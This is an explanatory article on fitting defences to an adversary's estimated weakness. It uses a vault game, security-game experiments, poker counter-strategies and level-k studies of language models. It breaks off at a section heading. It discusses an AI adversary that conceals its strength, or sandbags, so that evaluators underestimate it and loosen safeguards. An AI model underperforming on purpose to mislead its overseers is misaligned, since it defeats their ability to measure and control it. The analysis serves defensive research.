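# Underestimating an AI adversary by fitting safeguards to its current weakness

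## What does it mean to fit a defence to an opponent's weakness?

Opponent modelling means estimating how another party will choose and planning against that estimate, rather than against the best choices the party could make. Poker programs do this, as do some coast guards and park rangers. Guards, inspections and audits cost money, so a defender who knows that the other side plays badly can save a lot by covering only the places where bad choices will lead it to attack. If the other side plays better than estimated, it can attack the places the defender deliberately left uncovered.

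An AI opponent is a learned adversary, meaning that its strategy comes from training and can change with more training, more computation or better tools. The defender needs to estimate its strategic competence, which is its skill at choosing well when the result depends on what others choose and expect. The estimate can be too low if the system has since improved, or if it played below its ability while the defender was watching.

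A game small enough to solve by hand illustrates most of the ideas. One guard protects two vaults, one holding 3 units of value and the other holding 1. Each night an attacker picks a vault and takes its contents unless the guard is there. The attacker's gain is the defender's loss, which makes this a zero-sum game. The defender chooses only the probability *p* of posting the guard at the large vault. The defender then loses an average of 3(1 − *p*) if the attacker picks the large vault and *p* if the attacker picks the small one.

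### From indifferent nature to the perfect attacker

The most relaxed assumption is that the defender has no opponent. Theorists call this a game against nature, as in the title of Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951). Attacks follow fixed odds, whatever the defender does. Suppose they fall on each vault half the time. The expected loss is then 1.5 − *p*, so the guard should stand at the large vault every night, and the loss averages 0.5.

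A more suspicious defender ranks plans by their worst outcome and chooses the one whose worst outcome is best, which is called the maximin strategy. Shubik, in *A Note on Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, contrasts the two attitudes with a pair of actions. The first yields 1 or 9, depending on what the environment does, and the second yields 2 or 7. If both outcomes are equally likely, the first action has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. Someone who believes the environment is "out to get him" takes the second, which cannot yield less than 2. In the vault game, the maximin strategy posts the guard at the large vault three nights in four. An attack on either vault then causes an average loss of 0.75, so the attacker's choice no longer matters.

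Security researchers usually assume an attacker who wants to harm the defender and makes no mistakes. In the standard *Stackelberg security game*, the attacker always finds a best response, meaning the choice that does best against the other side's strategy. The defender moves first and commits to a randomised allocation of guards. The attacker learns the probabilities, but not where the guards will be on a given day, and picks a target. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two guards and four targets of unequal value, where the best plan covers the targets with probabilities 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.66. The attacker's expected payoff then works out to zero at every target, apart from rounding. Software based on such games began randomising checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles airport in 2007, and a related system began scheduling US air marshals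 in 2009.

In zero-sum games, as De Nittis and Trovò (2018) note in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, the Stackelberg solution and the maximin strategy coincide. That gives a natural baseline for measuring how much risk any other plan takes. Exploitability is how much a strategy can lose, relative to the value of the game, to an opponent that best-responds to it. The value of the vault game is a loss of 0.75, so for a guard plan *p*

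$$\text{exploitability}(p) = \max\{3(1-p),\; p\} - 0.75$$

Guarding the large vault every night has an exploitability of 0.25, because a competent attacker takes the small vault each time. A defender who has seen a long run of attacks on the small vault, and treats their frequency as fixed odds, will guard the small vault instead. A best-responding attacker then takes 3 from the large vault, which raises the exploitability to 2.25.

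### Counting steps of reasoning

People reason about their opponents, but imperfectly, and behavioural game theory has two main ways of describing this. One is the *level-k* model, which classifies players by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player does not reason about others, a level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player, and so on.

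The classic illustration is a guessing game. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, asked groups of 15 to 18 people to write down a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to a set fraction of the group's average. When the fraction is two-thirds, level-0 players guess 50 on average, a level-1 player guesses about 33, and a level-2 player guesses about 22. If the reasoning continues forever, it ends at zero, the game's only equilibrium (a set of choices that nobody gains by changing alone). Nobody in Nagel's two-thirds groups chose zero in the first round. The average was about 37 and many guesses were near 33 or 22. The best available guess was about 25, so someone who had reasoned all the way to the equilibrium would have lost to someone who had stopped after two steps.

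This is the clearest case for modelling weakness, because the best choice depends on how far the others actually think. A *cognitive hierarchy* model refines this by having each player expect a mixture of all the lower levels. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume that the number of thinking steps follows a Poisson distribution, a spread over whole numbers set by a single parameter, the average. An average of about 1.5 steps fitted data from many games. With that average there are 1.5 one-step players for every zero-step player, so a two-step player expects a group average of 40 and guesses about 27, whereas a plain level-2 player guesses 22.

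In both models, every player above level 0 believes that nobody else thinks as far ahead as he does. Camerer and colleagues support this assumption by pointing to limits of working memory and evidence of overconfidence. A defender who measures an attacker at level 2 and best-responds becomes a level-3 player, whose plan doesn't allow for an attacker at level 3 or 4.

### Measuring mistakes

The other approach leaves depth aside and asks how often a player gets it wrong. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought statistical models of noisy choice into game theory. Better options attract more choices, but worse ones still attract some. In the usual version the probability of choosing option *j* is proportional to exp(λ × its value):

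$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\lambda v_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda v_k}}$$

Here *v* is an option's expected value to the chooser and λ is the rationality parameter. At λ = 0 every option is equally likely, and as λ grows without limit, the choice approaches a perfect best response. In McKelvey and Palfrey's model, every player chooses noisily and expects the others to do the same. Security researchers commonly model only the attacker as noisy and let the defender optimise against the attacker's noisy choices.

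Suppose the guard stands at the large vault every night, so that attacking it is worth 0 and attacking the small vault is worth 1. An attacker with λ = 0 picks the small vault half the time, one with λ = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and one with λ = 5 picks it more than 99% of the time. Fitting the model means estimating λ from the attacker's choices. If the attacker chose the small vault on 73 nights out of 100, the λ that makes this record most probable is ln(73/27), or about 1. Because λ is measured per unit of value, doubling the value of everything in the vaults has the same effect as doubling λ, so an estimate made at one level of stakes may not hold at another.

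Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Best Response* that, under this formula, an attacker is equally likely to choose targets it values equally, whatever λ is. In the vault game, the maximin strategy makes the two vaults equally valuable to the attacker, so a cautious defender who plays it will see a fifty-fifty split whether the attacker is blundering or nearly flawless. The defender can learn λ only by giving up some of the safety that maximin provides.

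Field data often look good enough to justify modelling an attacker's limits. De Nittis and Trovò point out that poachers attack often, do little surveillance beforehand and leave plenty of records, which makes such a model both more necessary and easier to fit. The fitted model can still misdescribe how people behave. In one set of experiments with human subjects, the weights that best matched the data implied that people were drawn to heavily guarded targets, although they were in fact attacking moderately and lightly guarded ones. Researchers corrected this with a curve for how people perceive probabilities. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, replaced the formula with a neural network trained on 5,000 simulated past encounters per game. Their method needs no theory of the attacker's limits, but it still describes whichever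 attacker produced the data.

### When the opponent comes out of training

With human opponents that last condition is often tolerable, because the next poacher resembles the previous one. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) offers a reason to expect less stability from AI. Human players cluster at one or two steps of reasoning even with ample time and paper, and the paper reports that behavioural economists attribute this cap to things like working memory and attention, which do not change from one year to the next. The depth a reasoning model can reach depends instead on its compute budget, the length of text it can work with, and its training. An operator can raise the compute budget by changing a setting.

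So a λ or a level fitted to an AI system describes one version, under one set of conditions, on the date of the data. Changing the conditions alone can greatly change the result. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) had four language models play games in which each depth of reasoning called for a particular move. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the depth from them. In a bargaining game, DeepSeek v4 Pro found the correct move in 86.5% of trials with the description and in 0.5% with the past moves. In a different game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the past moves, at 81% compared with 49% with the description. A tester who had run only one condition would have badly misjudged what either model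 could do in the other.

Comparisons between results from different years need the same care. *CHBench* (2025), a benchmark that fits cognitive hierarchy models to language models' choices, stopped at level 4 because higher levels barely improved the fit. A year later, Zhang and Sarkar found that several models were mostly accurate at depths up to ten. Some of that difference may be progress, but Zhang and Sarkar described the opponent's depth to the models, so the two results are not directly comparable. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesises that reasoning depth rises with model size, and suggests that an agent holds its level within a repeated game. If both are true, a defender could grow confident in an estimate after hundreds of rounds of steady play and still have no warning that the next, larger model will reason more deeply.

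### Growth and concealment

An estimate can be too low for two reasons. One is *growth*, where the estimate was right when the defender made it, but the opponent has since had more training, more computation or better tools, or has learned from playing. Even people outgrow an estimate within an hour. In Nagel's two-thirds groups, the median guesses ranged from 28 to 35 in the first round and from 3 to 10 in the fourth. Most players still reasoned about two steps, but they started from the previous round's average instead of from 50. A forecaster who knew exactly how many steps players reasoned, but kept 50 as the starting point, would still have guessed far too high.

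In *concealment* the estimate was wrong from the start, because the opponent chose what the defender saw. For example, an attacker might pick vaults at random for a hundred nights, so the defender fits λ at about 0 and moves the guard permanently to the large vault. On night 101 the attacker begins to take the small vault every time. The attacker may have been unable to do better during those hundred nights and improved afterwards, or it may have been sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The hundred-night record can be identical in both cases.

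Growth and concealment need different remedies, which is the main reason to distinguish them. New measurements correct an estimate that growth has made outdated, provided they come often enough. If the opponent is concealing its strength, more measurements of the same kind make things worse, since another hundred nights of random play only narrow the error bars around the wrong number. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026), on poker programs that adapt to their opponents, warns that the evidence about an opponent may be "sparse, deceptive, or non-stationary". Deceptive evidence corresponds to concealment and non-stationary evidence to growth. Sparse evidence is the ordinary statistical problem, and can push an estimate up as easily as down.

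The claim to test is that a safeguard set by such an estimate can fail without changing anything the defender sees. The vault game alone does not establish this, because an empty vault is easy to notice. Establishing it requires settings where the loss is hidden, or where the defender learns of losses only through the safeguard that failed.

Misjudging an attacker's weakness does not always do much damage. Rahman and colleagues planned the placement of decoys on computer networks using an assumed value of λ, which measures how reliably the attacker picks the best target. They varied both the assumed and the true λ between 0.5 and 50. In all 144 comparisons, the plan built on the assumed λ beat the plan built for a perfect best responder, even where the assumption was far too low. The perfect-response plan depended on an indifferent attacker breaking ties in the defender's favour, which noisy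 attackers do not reliably do. Against simulated attackers who put most or all of their weight on the single best target, a plan fitted to λ = 2 did worse than the perfect-response plan, but by only 0.12 to 0.24 points, when typical losses were above 70. The two plans covered almost the same machines, so a wrong λ made little difference. The error could have done much more damage if the defender had used the estimate to leave most targets uncovered.

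## What is gained by modelling a weak opponent as weak, and what is lost if it is strong?

The vault game is small enough that both the gain and the loss can be calculated exactly. A guard who stands at the large vault with probability 3/4 loses an average of 0.75 per attack, whatever the attacker does. Under any other plan, the average loss depends on which vault the attacker chooses.

Guarding the large vault every night lowers the average loss from 0.75 to 0.5 if the attacker picks a vault at random, but raises it to 1 if the attacker plays the best response, so the defender risks 0.25 to gain 0.25.

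An attacker with λ = 1 makes fewer mistakes, which leaves less to gain. It also reacts to the guard, so the calculation has to allow for attacks shifting as the plan changes. If *q* is the probability that this attacker goes for the large vault, the formula for noisy choice gives

$$q = \frac{e^{3(1-p)}}{e^{3(1-p)}+e^{p}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{4p-3}}, \qquad \text{loss}(p) = 3(1-p)\,q + p\,(1-q)$$

The loss is smallest at *p* ≈ 0.88. The attacker still goes for the large vault 37% of the time, and the average loss is about 0.69. Against the same plan, a best responder takes the small vault, and the loss is 0.88. So the defender does 0.06 better if the model is right and 0.13 worse if the attacker is perfect.

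| Probability of guarding the large vault | Loss to a random attacker | Loss to an attacker with λ = 1 | Loss to a best responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (maximin) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.88 (fitted to λ = 1) | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 1 (fitted to random choice) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Rearranging the loss shows how wrong the estimate can be before it does harm:

$$\text{loss}(p) - 0.75 = (4p-3)\left(\tfrac{1}{4} - q\right)$$

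Any plan that guards the large vault more than three nights in four therefore beats maximin exactly when the attacker goes there more than a quarter of the time. Always guarding the large vault beats maximin until the attacker's λ reaches ln 3, or about 1.1. The plan fitted to λ = 1 beats maximin until the true λ reaches about 2.1. For every fitted λ above roughly a half, the plan beats maximin until the true λ is about 2.1 times the fitted value, and the possible loss is about twice the possible gain.

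The defender can underestimate λ by half and still do slightly better than with no model at all. If the attacker either has λ = 1 or is perfect, the fitted plan is worth using as long as the chance of a perfect attacker is below about a third.

### Experiments with human attackers

In the vault game, the attacker's mistakes can only help the defender, because one side's loss is the other's gain. In most security games, though, the two sides value targets differently, and an attacker can mistakenly choose a target that is bad for both of them. This gives defenders a second reason to model weakness, and the effect is clear in experiments with people.

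In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) built an online game modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Three guards protect eight gates. The player sees the reward for opening each gate, the penalty for getting caught there and the probability that a guard is behind it, then picks one. Players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and won or lost a cent per point. The researchers tested ten guard plans for each of seven sets of payoffs, and at least 80 people played each of the 70 combinations.

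The plans built on quantal response used a λ of 0.55 or 0.76, depending on which earlier data it was estimated from. On average, both did significantly better than maximin with all seven sets of payoffs, and significantly better than a plan for a perfectly rational attacker with six of the seven. But the worst result against any individual player was generally better under maximin, as the vault game would suggest.

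The plan for a perfectly rational attacker also did badly by that measure. It and one other plan, which assumed that players maximise a psychologically adjusted value, had the lowest worst case of all the plans tested. A perfect attacker never goes for a gate with a poor reward and a heavy penalty, so a defender who expects perfection can leave that gate almost unguarded. Yet about 10% of players chose a gate that offered them a reward of 1 against a penalty of 10. Two of the rival plans, which prepared only for small mistakes, guarded it at most 5% of the time, and the defender lost 6 points on each unguarded visit. In a game that isn't zero-sum, then, assuming a perfect opponent is not the same as being careful.

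The players got no feedback on their results until the experiment was over. That kept the data clean, but it also meant nobody could get better at attacking a plan by playing against it.

#### A defence that avoids modelling the attacker

A wrong estimate of λ can still hurt, and in 2012 Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH that does without one. MATCH assumes that the attacker will make the best choice, but limits the damage if it doesn't. If the attacker picks a target that is worse for itself by some amount, the defender's result may fall below the planned one by at most β times that amount. With β = 1, an attacker who gives up 2 points by choosing badly can cost the defender at most 2 points. Setting β to 0 gives the same worst-case guarantee as maximin, and a very large β gives back the usual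 plan for a perfect attacker. (In a zero-sum game the constraint never binds, so MATCH would just guard the large vault three nights in four.)

Pita and colleagues tested MATCH against the quantal-response plan in 104 settings, with 363 people playing 8,823 games. MATCH did as well or better in over 90% of the settings, even though they had carefully tuned the quantal-response plan's λ and left MATCH's β at 1 throughout. This result casts doubt on whether modelling the attacker is worth the effort.

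In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) doubted the quantal response model, which assumes that people respond to expected value and so requires them to multiply probabilities by payoffs. They replaced expected value with a weighted sum of the probability that a target is guarded, the reward and the penalty, and estimated the weights from only 33 people playing 10 games. The new model's predictions were statistically compatible with players' choices in 51% of 100 test settings, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

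In new experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games, the defence built on the new model significantly beat MATCH in 13 of 22 settings and significantly lost in one. Against versions of MATCH that borrowed the weighted sum and tuned β, its lead narrowed to five wins and three losses. The experimenters had picked settings where the competing methods gave clearly different plans, so these counts do not estimate how often modelling would help in a typical security problem, but they show that a defence built on a good model of human weakness can beat one without such a model.

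#### When the attackers are experts

Nguyen and colleagues then tested the defence, with its weights still fitted to online workers, against 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit. This is close to using safeguards fitted to a weak AI against a stronger one. The defence did better than the plan for a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 settings, and significantly better in 19 of them.

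The fitted defence lost most of its advantage over MATCH, though. It had the higher average in 11 of the 22 settings, down from 16 with online workers. Its significant wins fell from 13 to six, while MATCH's rose from one to three. Some of the fall in significant wins may reflect the smaller number of players, but the averages also shifted towards MATCH.

The experts were not much stronger. Fitting ordinary quantal response gave them a λ of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers. When one target is a point better than another, a λ of 0.77 means choosing it about 2.2 times as often, and a λ of 0.91 about 2.5 times as often. This increase in λ is well inside the factor of two that the vault game tolerates, so the fitted defence's survival is reassuring but is little evidence of how it would do against an opponent whose λ goes up tenfold.

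In a larger version of the game, with 24 targets and nine guards, the old weights produced eight significant wins over MATCH and three losses. Nguyen and colleagues then re-estimated the weights from 388 choices in the larger game, and the new weights produced 11 wins and one loss. They did not try this with the experts because they had too little access to them.

### An advantage that comes from ties

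More recently, the fitted plan won all 144 comparisons in the decoy study by Rahman and colleagues, which looks like the strongest evidence for fitted defences. In the 16-machine network, with vulnerabilities scored on version 3 of the industry's standard severity scale, it led the perfect-rationality plan by 0.03 to 0.49 points. But the lead came from ties, so it doesn't show that underestimating an attacker is safe.

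A standard Stackelberg plan usually leaves the attacker indifferent between several targets, and the usual calculation assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the one the defender likes best. A noisy attacker splits its attacks evenly among them. If *T* is the set of tied targets and *D* is the defender's payoff when the attacker chooses a given one, the calculation overstates the plan's value by

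$$\Delta = \max_{t \in T} D_t - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} D_t$$

In the 16-machine network, five targets were tied: three copies of a vulnerable server and two gateways. The calculation put the defender's loss at 76.92. But an attack on a gateway causes a loss of about 78.2, and since each target receives a fifth of the attacks, the loss should average about 77.4. Rahman and colleagues measured between 77.41 and 77.45. Under the older version of the scoring system, nine targets were tied, with losses from 63.1 to 91.7, and the calculation underestimated the defender's loss by about 17 points.

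The fitted plan allows for the split in advance whichever λ the defender assumes, so even poor estimates of λ won. This is a good reason not to trust favourable tie-breaking, but it has little to do with whether the defender judged the attacker's strength correctly. The same advantage cannot arise in the vault game, or in any other zero-sum game, because targets that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

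Even here, underestimating the attacker reduced the defender's gain. Against an attacker with λ = 50, a defender who assumed λ = 2 did 0.29 points better than the perfect-rationality plan, while one who assumed λ = 50 did 0.49 points better. The underestimate therefore lost about two-fifths of the available gain. The loss was small because the competing plans protected nearly the same machines. The game also lasts only one round, so the attacker has no chance to learn.

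In 2007, poker researchers ran a fairer test of underestimation, in which the defender fitted its whole strategy to one opponent's weaknesses and then played a different opponent.

### Counter-strategies that break

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling built a counter-strategy for each of seven poker programs of varying quality. The programs played two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The researchers watched each program play, typically for 5 million hands, and counted how often it folded, called or raised in each kind of situation. They treated those frequencies as its strategy and computed a best response in a simplified version of the game. Then they played every counter-strategy against all seven programs and an eighth that approximated equilibrium play.

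Winnings were measured in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750, and telling apart two players whose skill differs by 10 would take more than a million hands.

Each counter-strategy beat the program it was built for, sometimes by a wide margin. The counter-strategy for a program called A60 won 2,170 per hand against it, about 23 times what the near-equilibrium program won against A60. But it lost an average of 472 per hand against the other seven opponents. A60 is a terrible player, but every counter-strategy built for another program lost to it because they weren't designed for its particular weaknesses.

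Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it ran. The counter-strategy built for S1399 won 75 from S1239, whereas the one built for S1239 won 106. A small difference in the opponent's computation, with no change of method, reduced the defender's gain by about 30%.

The near-equilibrium program, which did not model any opponent, lost to none of the seven and averaged 56 across the field. The seven counter-strategies averaged between −148 and 3, even counting their big wins over their own targets.

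### Keeping some doubt about the model

Johanson and colleagues wanted a strategy that would profit from a correct model without losing heavily when the model was wrong. In their motivating example, a player has a model of last year's version of an opposing program and guesses that the new version will play 75% of hands as before and the rest in some unknown way. The researchers turned that guess into a game.

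Each hand of the modified game begins with a random draw that is hidden from the player. With probability *c*, the opponent has to play exactly as the model predicts. Otherwise it may play however it likes, including in whatever way does most damage. The player needs one strategy for both cases, which comes from solving the game for an equilibrium. Johanson and colleagues call this strategy a *restricted Nash response*. They write *p* where this section writes *c*, since *p* is already the guard's probability here. The value of *c* acts as a confidence setting for the model. At *c* = 0 the result is ordinary equilibrium play, and at *c* = 1 it is a plain best response to the model.

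They also proved that no strategy can do better against the model than the resulting one without being more exploitable.

In the vault game, let the model be an attacker who chooses at random. The guard then minimises

$$c\,(1.5 - p) + (1-c)\,\max\{3(1-p),\; p\}$$

When *c* is below one half, the best plan is the maximin plan, *p* = 3/4. When *c* is above one half, the guard should always stand at the large vault. No plan in between does better than both, because each extra unit of exposure brings the same gain against a random attacker until the guard is there every night.

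In poker the choice is more gradual, and the first adjustments to a weak opponent gain the most for the exploitability they add. In the curves Johanson and colleagues plotted, winnings against the modelled opponent rise steeply with exploitability and then flatten. A player near the far end can cut exploitability drastically and give up only a small part of the winnings. The vault game has a similar curve when the attacker has λ = 1. The full adjustment to *p* = 0.88 cuts the expected loss by 0.064 and adds 0.131 of exploitability. Going half as far, to about 0.815, keeps three-quarters of the gain and adds only half as much exploitability.

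For the poker tournament, they chose *c* separately for each opponent so that exploitability was near 100. The averages below cover all eight opponents, including the one each strategy was built to beat.

| Modelled program | Best response: against that program | Best response: average | Restricted Nash response: against that program | Restricted Nash response: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
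| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

The improvement is large in every case, and the worst single result for any of the robust strategies was a loss of 45. Only four of the seven robust strategies beat the near-equilibrium program's average of 56. The one aimed at A60 made about 7 per hand against the other seven opponents, while the near-equilibrium program made about 51 against them. A wrong model therefore still reduced winnings, but by a bounded amount.

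These strategies may be more useful as a set of options for a program to choose from. Johanson and colleagues gave an adaptive program four of them and let it shift towards whichever was winning the most. Against two independently written competition programs that had played no part in the modelling, it won more than the near-equilibrium program did. The same adaptive program did poorly when it chose among four plain best responses instead.

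#### What the confidence setting leaves out

The efficiency proof measures gains against the model, which may not match the opponent. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) examines models built from limited data. The opponent was a slightly over-aggressive program similar to one called Orange. As the confidence setting increased, winnings against the model kept rising, but beyond a point winnings against the actual program fell. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising the confidence setting made the counter-strategy both easier to exploit and worse at exploiting.

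How the data was collected mattered as much as the quantity. A million games of the target playing against itself were useless for building restricted Nash responses. The target avoids some situations in its ordinary play, so those games don't show how it would behave there, and the model uses a default guess that the target always calls. A million games against a crude opponent that never folds worked much better, because that opponent put the target in positions it would normally avoid.

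*Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Sinha, Kar and Tambe, 2015) explains why models that predicted attacks accurately sometimes produced poor defences. According to the paper, a defender who has tried only a few guard plans learns only how attackers respond to those plans, however many attacks are recorded. Choosing a new plan requires knowing how attackers would respond to it, so the data need to cover a variety of defender strategies.

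Johanson and Bowling's remedy, the *data biased response*, sets confidence in the opponent model separately for each decision, according to how reliable the model is there. Where the player has seen little, the modified game leaves the opponent nearly free to choose its own action. This handles sparse data well, but it works less well against an opponent that has improved since it was observed, because the model gets the most confidence at the decisions observed most often, and those observations may all describe the old version.

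### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A defender can also refuse to take any overall risk. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes the aim as profiting from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. Ganzfried and Sandholm worked out when this is possible and how to do it. When an opponent makes a choice that loses ground even against equilibrium play, the player gains what they call a gift. The player keeps a running total of gifts and deviates from equilibrium only so far that the total would cover the losses if the opponent responded perfectly.

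In the original vault game, even the most careless attacker gives the defender no gifts, because while the guard plays maximin the defender loses 0.75 whichever vault is attacked. Any deviation from maximin on the first night would expose the defender to a loss above 0.75, with no earlier gains to offset it. The defender therefore cannot safely exploit a random attacker in this game, even though an unsafe plan would cut the loss by a third.

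Adding an empty closet changes this. If an attacker wastes a night on the closet, the defender loses nothing, which is 0.75 better than the value of the game. Guarding the large vault every night risks losing 0.25 more per night than that value, so one wasted attack offsets three nights of the added risk. If the attacker turns out to be perfect and takes the small vault on all three nights, the defender has lost 3 units over four nights, the same 0.75 average that maximin guarantees. The defender then returns to maximin until the attacker wastes another night.

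The running total must use averages over the guard's own random choices, because using actual results would count a lucky night as a gift. The limit also doesn't depend on any estimate of the attacker's λ. A model may guide which deviation the guard makes, but the size of the deviation depends on what the attacker has already lost. An attacker who fakes weakness to lure the guard out of position must therefore take losses first.

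The method is hard to use in practice because it needs the value of the game and an equilibrium strategy. Jeary and Turrini point out that researchers usually know these only in small games, and that methods for computing them do not extend to the largest forms of poker, where strong programs work from approximations. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, argue that the traditional guarantee is too strict in such games, because a program that isn't trying to exploit anybody is already somewhat exploitable. They propose requiring only that adapting to an opponent not make the program more exploitable. They also note that existing methods for balancing exploitation against risk are often vulnerable to modelling errors and deceptive opponents.

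### Poker programs that learn to exploit

Two systems from 2026 learn the whole process from experience, including how far to depart from equilibrium. Both play small forms of poker, for which researchers can compute equilibrium strategies exactly. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a neural network in two stages. It first learned to predict opponents' actions while playing an equilibrium strategy. It then learned to move towards a best response, with a stronger pull back to equilibrium when the opponent's play was close to equilibrium. They tested it in Leduc Hold'em, which has six cards and two rounds of betting, against 12 opponents with built-in weaknesses.

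StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) more per hand than an equilibrium program did on the same deals. Most of that gain came from one opponent, an extreme over-raiser from whom it won an extra 0.821 per hand. The average gain against the other 11 opponents was about 0.04. Against an equilibrium opponent, StratFormer did 0.050 worse than the equilibrium program did.

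StratFormer also did worse than equilibrium play against the three opponents with the mildest habits. The largest shortfall, 0.171, came against a player who called slightly too often. Caen and colleagues suspect that StratFormer bluffed too much against this player, who rarely folded. StratFormer was trained extensively to predict its opponents, but it still responded poorly to a real weakness. Exploiting a near-equilibrium opponent gains little, so such mistakes easily outweigh the gain.

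In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) gave a poker program a record of all the earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc Hold'em, it won about 1.10 big blinds per hand from the weak styles it had trained against and 1.16 from styles it had never met. With the record hidden, the same program won 0.54 and 0.52, so about half of its winnings depended on the record. Against an equilibrium opponent, it lost slightly.

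The weak opponents in that test follow fixed rules and never respond to losing. One of them, used in a simpler game, switches every 50 hands between raising wildly and always folding, but it doesn't improve either. The results show that a program can recognise new kinds of bad play, but they give no information about an opponent that starts badly and gets better.

An equilibrium opponent is also a mild test of safety. In the vault game, the equilibrium attacker goes for the large vault one night in four. With *q* = 1/4, the loss formula gives exactly 0.75 for every guard plan. A defender who always guards the large vault would therefore lose the same average amount in this test as one playing maximin, although a best responder would take 1 unit every night. Poker is less extreme because an equilibrium opponent does profit from some outright mistakes, so the small losses in the two 2026 tests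 are evidence against gross blunders. Measuring how much an opponent could win after working out these programs' habits requires a best responder.

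## Does observed play show how deeply an opponent can reason?

The gains and losses in the vault game depended on how far the attacker's true strength was from the defender's estimate. The defender forms that estimate by watching the attacker's choices. But players who reason to different depths may make the same choice, and a player who can reason deeply may have no incentive to do so.

### Different levels, same move

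Zhang and Sarkar illustrate the first difficulty with a game in which two players divide a pool of items. Each player names the bundle they want without seeing the other's claim. If the pool covers both claims, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Suppose the pool holds three books and two hats, and a level-0 player asks for two books and one hat. A level-1 player expects that claim and asks for what it leaves, which is one book and one hat. A level-2 player expects the level-1 claim and asks for the remaining two books and one hat, just as the level-0 player did. The claims keep alternating, so an observer cannot tell a player who ignores the other side from one who thinks two, four or any other even number of steps ahead. Zhang and Sarkar point out that researchers had already used a version of this game to measure how deeply language models reason.

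Their remedy is a condition that a game has to meet before anyone reads levels off it. Write $a^{(k)}$ for the action a level-*k* player chooses. The game is *level-K distinguishable* if

$$a^{(j)} \neq a^{(k)} \quad \text{for all } 0 \le j < k \le K$$

In words, no two levels up to *K* choose the same action. In a game with *n* options, the chain of best responses must eventually return to an earlier choice, so the game can separate at most *n* levels, counting level 0.

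The vault game has only two options and meets this standard poorly. Suppose that level-0 players on both sides choose at random and that neither side sees the other's choice. A level-1 attacker attacks the large vault. Attackers at levels 2 and 3 expect a guard there and attack the small one. Attackers at levels 4 and 5 expect the guard to be at the small vault, so they attack the large one, just as a level-1 attacker does. A defender who sees attacks on the large vault and concludes that the attacker is at level 1 could be facing one at level 4.

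### Depth that the situation does not call for

A game that separates every level still shows only the level a player chose to use. Someone who can think five steps ahead, but expects a level-1 opponent, does best by playing at level 2. So in the simplest case

$$\text{observed level} = \min\{\text{own capacity},\; 1 + \text{level expected of the opponent}\}$$

Agranov, Potamites and colleagues tested this in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (2012) by changing what players believed about their opponents while keeping the game the same. They had 329 students play the two-thirds guessing game in groups of eight. Some students played against each other, some against seven economics graduate students with training in such games, and some against seven computers that picked numbers at random.

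Against the random computers, the best guess for anyone who can reason at least one step is 31.8, slightly below 33 because a player's own guess counts towards the average. Of the students who played them, 49% guessed between 30 and 37, the range for level 1. A similar share in the other two groups reasoned at least one step, but many went further. Among students playing each other, 25% guessed at level 1, 18% at level 2 and 8% at level 3. Against the graduate students, 10% guessed below 1, which nobody did against fellow students. A tester who used only the computers would have put all the deeper reasoners at level 1.

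A fourth group of 54 students made eight guesses in one sitting, each against a different mix of seven opponents, from all computers to all graduate students. The average guess fell each time a graduate student replaced a computer. About 43% of the students lowered their guesses steadily, from an average of 34.3 to 16.2, or from about level 1 to nearly level 3. Another 44% changed their guesses without any pattern. When Agranov and colleagues fitted a cognitive hierarchy model to all 54 students, the average number of thinking steps was 0.81 against the computers and 1.62 against the graduate students. These estimates are rough and their error ranges overlap, but the fitted depth doubled even though the same students made every guess and received no feedback in between.

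An attacker's beliefs about the guard affect how deeply it appears to reason, which is a problem for a defender trying to measure its ability. An attacker who thinks the guard follows a fixed routine needs only one step of reasoning to beat it, so its play will look shallow. If the defender later brings in a cleverer guard and the attacker notices, the attacker may start to reason more deeply without having learned any new reasoning skills.

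#### The price of thinking

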